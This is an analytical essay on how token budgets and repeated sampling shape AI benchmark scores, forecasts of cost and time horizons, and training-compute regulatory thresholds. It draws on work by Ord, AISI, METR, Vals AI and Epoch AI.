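Comparing scores of this kind requires knowing how many attempts the model made, how one was chosen, and how much compute they used. Coverage of Claude's launch shows how easily readers can be misled about the first two. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, a news article on the release, compared Claude's 84.8% on GPQA with 79.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude's single-attempt score was 78.2%, which would have put it slightly behind o3-mini instead of 5 points ahead. The same article presents Claude's 70.3% on SWE-bench Verified as an average over 16 trials and doesn't mention the scoring model that picked the attempts.

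The article also gives a score of 84.6% for xAI's Grok 3, using a majority vote over 64 attempts. That differs from Claude's score by less than half a question. According to Louie, Grok scored 80.2% with a single attempt, 2 points more than Claude, so it gained less from parallel sampling. If the two models' attempts were equally long, Claude needed four times as many tokens, plus a scoring model, to reach about the same score.

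## Using the curve in a forecast

A curve like Claude's is a fair guide to what the same model would score with more tokens, over a limited range. It doesn't predict the scores of later models well, because each new model has its own curve.

### The same model with more tokens

On MATH level 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained about 19 points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the slope is b, gaining g points takes 10^(g/b) times as many tokens. Ten more points therefore cost 10^(10/19), or about 3.4 times the tokens, and 20 more points cost about 11 times. The slope sits inside an exponent, so an error in it matters more the further ahead one forecasts:

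| Slope, in points per tenfold | Tokens for 10 more points | Tokens for 20 more points |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4.6 times | 22 times |
| 19 | 3.4 times | 11 times |
| 30 | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |

These slopes are close to those for GPQA Diamond, MATH level 5 and the mock AIME. The multipliers are for tokens used, so the token budget has to rise by a larger factor.

Above about 80% accuracy, a standard S-curve (a logistic curve) is safer for forecasting than a straight line because it levels off before 100%. Claude already scored 91% on MATH level 5, so it couldn't gain another 10 points however many tokens it used. The straight line implies that reaching 96% would take 1.8 times as many tokens. An S-curve drawn through the same two ends of Claude's trend, 63% and 91% with a thirtyfold increase in tokens between them, implies about 5 times as many. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also notes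 that scores typically level off as reasoning time increases.

### How far later models moved

Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard shows what happened to the curve itself. Vals AI ran each model eight times on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 exams. Three of Anthropic's models compare as follows, with average tokens per problem:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.3% with 1,660 tokens | 44.6% with 26,500 tokens |
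| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.5% with 1,560 tokens | 76.3% with 19,810 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.9% with 1,310 tokens | 95.4% with 17,740 tokens |

The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply that accuracy rises 18.5 percentage points with each tenfold increase in tokens. Extending that line to 95.4% gives about 15 million tokens per problem. Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 95.4% with fewer tokens than the older model used to reach 44.6%. At list prices, both runs cost 40 to 45 cents per problem.

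The slope changed too. Sonnet 4 gained about 34 points per tenfold, nearly twice as much as its predecessor.

Some of the rise may come from memorization, since the exam problems and solutions were online before Anthropic finished training the later models. But curves also shifted on other tests. Ord found that OpenAI's o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, and that GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on GPQA Diamond and a programming benchmark. Vals AI stopped running AIME on new models in 2026 because the best ones scored so close to 100%.

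### Ord's argument about cost

If accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of tokens, then the tokens, money and energy needed rise exponentially with accuracy. In his article for Forethought, Ord calls this exponential growth the signature of brute force. He points out that Brown and colleagues got similar lines between about 20% and 80% just by sampling a model repeatedly, so a straight line can't show that a model is reasoning more efficiently than repeated guessing would. Ord would be more impressed by a steeper line or a higher plateau. Moving the curve to the left only divides the tokens needed for a given accuracy by a constant, which he considers modest progress against exponential growth.

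Ord's example was o3. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that a preview version had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy, with six attempts at each puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. ARC Prize now estimates that the higher score cost $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person.

Ord worked with earlier figures of about $3,000 and $3, a thousandfold gap. He assumed that each year better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 and the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.4, so costs fall about fourfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold fall takes five years. In January 2025, his best guess was that AI would beat o3's score at human cost in less than six years.

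Costs fell much faster than that. In December 2025, ARC Prize measured GPT-5.2 Pro at 90.5% for $11.64 per puzzle, about 390 times cheaper than o3 a year earlier. Ord's assumptions allowed for only a fourfold fall by then. His condition still wasn't quite met, because the price was two to four times what a person costs.

Part of the 390-fold fall may come from how ARC Prize estimated the starting price. It multiplied o3's 57 million tokens per puzzle by $80 per million, the rate for a premium version called o3-pro. At the $8 per million that Vals AI lists for ordinary o3, the same tokens would have cost $456, and the fall would have been about 39-fold, still roughly ten times what Ord assumed.

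The flatness of the curve helps explain the miss. Going from 6 attempts to 1,024 multiplied o3's compute by about 170 and added 11.8 points, or about 5 points per tenfold increase. A new model that scores 12 points higher than o3 for the same compute could therefore match o3's 1,024-attempt score with about 1/170 of the compute.

### Whether training can keep moving the curve

Ord expects such improvements to get harder, because reinforcement learning scales worse than test-time compute. On OpenAI's original o1 charts, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised AIME accuracy only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the rise produced by the same multiple of test-time compute. At half the slope, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times the compute instead of 100 times. Ord found much the same rate on a later OpenAI chart, where accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% across o1 and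 o3 over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

Early increases in reinforcement learning were cheap because it began as a tiny part of training. If it adds 1% to the cost of pre-training (the initial training on vast amounts of text), doing ten times as much adds only 10%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that reasoning training could catch up with total training compute within about a year if it kept growing tenfold every few months. After that, its growth would slow to about fourfold a year.

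Ord concluded in November 2025 that most future gains from this kind of training would require many more thinking tokens. The AIME results don't fit his conclusion well. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, scored 98.1% with 10,690 tokens per problem, while GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 had used more tokens and scored slightly lower. AIME was nearly saturated by then, so it is a weak test of his claim, but progress also continued on harder problems. According to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's newest model had reached 97.6% by September 2026 on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems.

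Ord's slopes come from one company's results on one kind of exam. They may well describe what more reinforcement learning does when everything else stays the same. But companies also improve their data and methods between models, and a chart of compute against accuracy doesn't separate the effect of those improvements from the effect of compute.

### Longer tasks take more tokens

Rising token use doesn't have to mean worse returns, since people usually take longer to do more work too. If a model uses 100 times as many tokens on a job that would take a person 100 times as long, its cost as a fraction of the human cost stays the same. Ord's worry applies when that fraction is rising, because AI then gets closer to the point where hiring a person is cheaper.

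AIME fits Ord's picture fairly well. Students have an average of 12 minutes per problem, and the hardest problems don't take hundreds of times as long as the easiest, so a hundredfold increase in tokens mostly means more effort on problems of similar size. The objection is much stronger for software and security work, where tasks run from minutes to weeks.

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares how long tasks take skilled people with the fewest tokens any AI agent needed to solve them. It covers 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks. The software tasks come from METR, an organisation that measures how well AI performs long tasks. AISI found a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If tokens grow as human time raised to that power, a job ten times as long takes 5 to 10 times the tokens, so longer jobs need no more tokens per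 human hour.

AISI's own examples don't match an exponent of at most 1. It says an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task and millions on an hour-long task, but with that exponent, sixty times the human time should need at most sixty times the tokens. The exponent may instead describe how human time grows with tokens. In that case, a job that takes a human ten times as long needs 10 to 27 times the tokens, and the tokens used per human hour could nearly triple.

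Even so, the cost starts very low. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. One of AISI's exercises, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. At similar prices, finishing it would cost a few tens of dollars, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time. The model's cost as a fraction of the expert's could still rise as models take on longer jobs, so it is worth measuring again for each generation.

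### Scores at much larger budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) tested how much ordinary evaluations miss by stopping models early. They gave six models, released by Anthropic and OpenAI between May 2025 and March 2026, up to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the text grew too long for a model, the model summarised its earlier work and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers, and in half the runs it received feedback on whether each answer was right.

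| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

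The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is about 6 points per tenfold increase, a third of Claude's slope on MATH level 5. The overall gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they didn't. Even the lower figure is inflated because McFadyen and colleagues, as with pass@N, counted a question as solved if any submission was right. The FrontierMath gain is even less reliable, since the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

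The HealthBench result is more solid. It covers 100 tasks, and a 600-fold increase in tokens barely raised the score. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and a model has no comparable way to check medical advice.

### Time horizons and token budgets

Many forecasts of AI progress now use time horizons instead of test scores. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR fits an S-curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Forecasters then extrapolate the rate at which the horizon doubles across successive models.

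A token limit makes progress look slower in this measurement. Long tasks need the most tokens, so the limit cuts them off first. Newer models lose the most because they could have finished those tasks, so the limit lowers the latest points on the trend more than the earlier ones.

AISI measured this effect on its cybersecurity tasks, using the stricter standard of an 80% success rate. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens. If that is the baseline, a 60% steeper trend means the horizon doubles every 2.9 months and grows about 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold.

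The same correction should not be applied to METR's trend. METR also limits tokens, but it checks afterwards whether each model had enough, and its tasks are mostly software, where McFadyen and colleagues found little gain beyond the usual budgets. METR also has difficulty finding long enough tasks. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Longer tasks will also need more tokens, so METR will have to keep raising its limits as horizons grow.

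*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that METR's doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The stable doubling time is reassuring about errors in the human task times, but the analysis didn't vary the token limits.

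The right budget depends on the forecast. The 50-million-token figure is more relevant for judging what a well-funded attacker could do. A cost limit makes more sense for predicting what ordinary users will get for a fixed price, and it should be the same for every model on the trend.

### Replacing training with inference

Some AI regulation uses training compute to decide which models need more oversight. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). If a developer can stay below such a threshold and make up the difference in performance with thinking tokens, the threshold becomes less effective.

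Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, used public test results to estimate how many more tokens a model needs when it is trained with less compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. A tenfold reduction in training compute therefore required 14.4 times as many tokens, or 1.16 orders of magnitude more, although Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25.

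Generating fourteen times the tokens probably takes less than fourteen times the computation, because models trained with less compute also tend to be smaller and to use less compute per token. Under a common rule for dividing training compute between model size and data, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters, so fourteen times the tokens would take only about 4.5 times the computation. The models with more training compute may also be newer and better designed, which would make training compute look more valuable than it is.

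The exchange rate also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released together, the larger trained with nine times as much compute. The larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one on a scientific programming test, but it gained less than the smaller one on a test of tool use.

Thinking tokens can't replace training indefinitely. Replacing a thousandfold increase in training at the same rate would take about 3,000 times the tokens, and Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off with more tokens in every period studied. A threshold therefore still limits what a model can do, though less tightly than the training figure alone suggests.

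Where extra thinking does help, the developer pays for it on every question. A 14-fold increase in cost is serious for a product with millions of users, but trivial for someone with a few important questions. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests falls by a median factor of 73 a year, which would cancel a 14-fold increase in about seven months. A developer could also pay the extra cost once, by having a model think at length about many problems and training a new model on the results.
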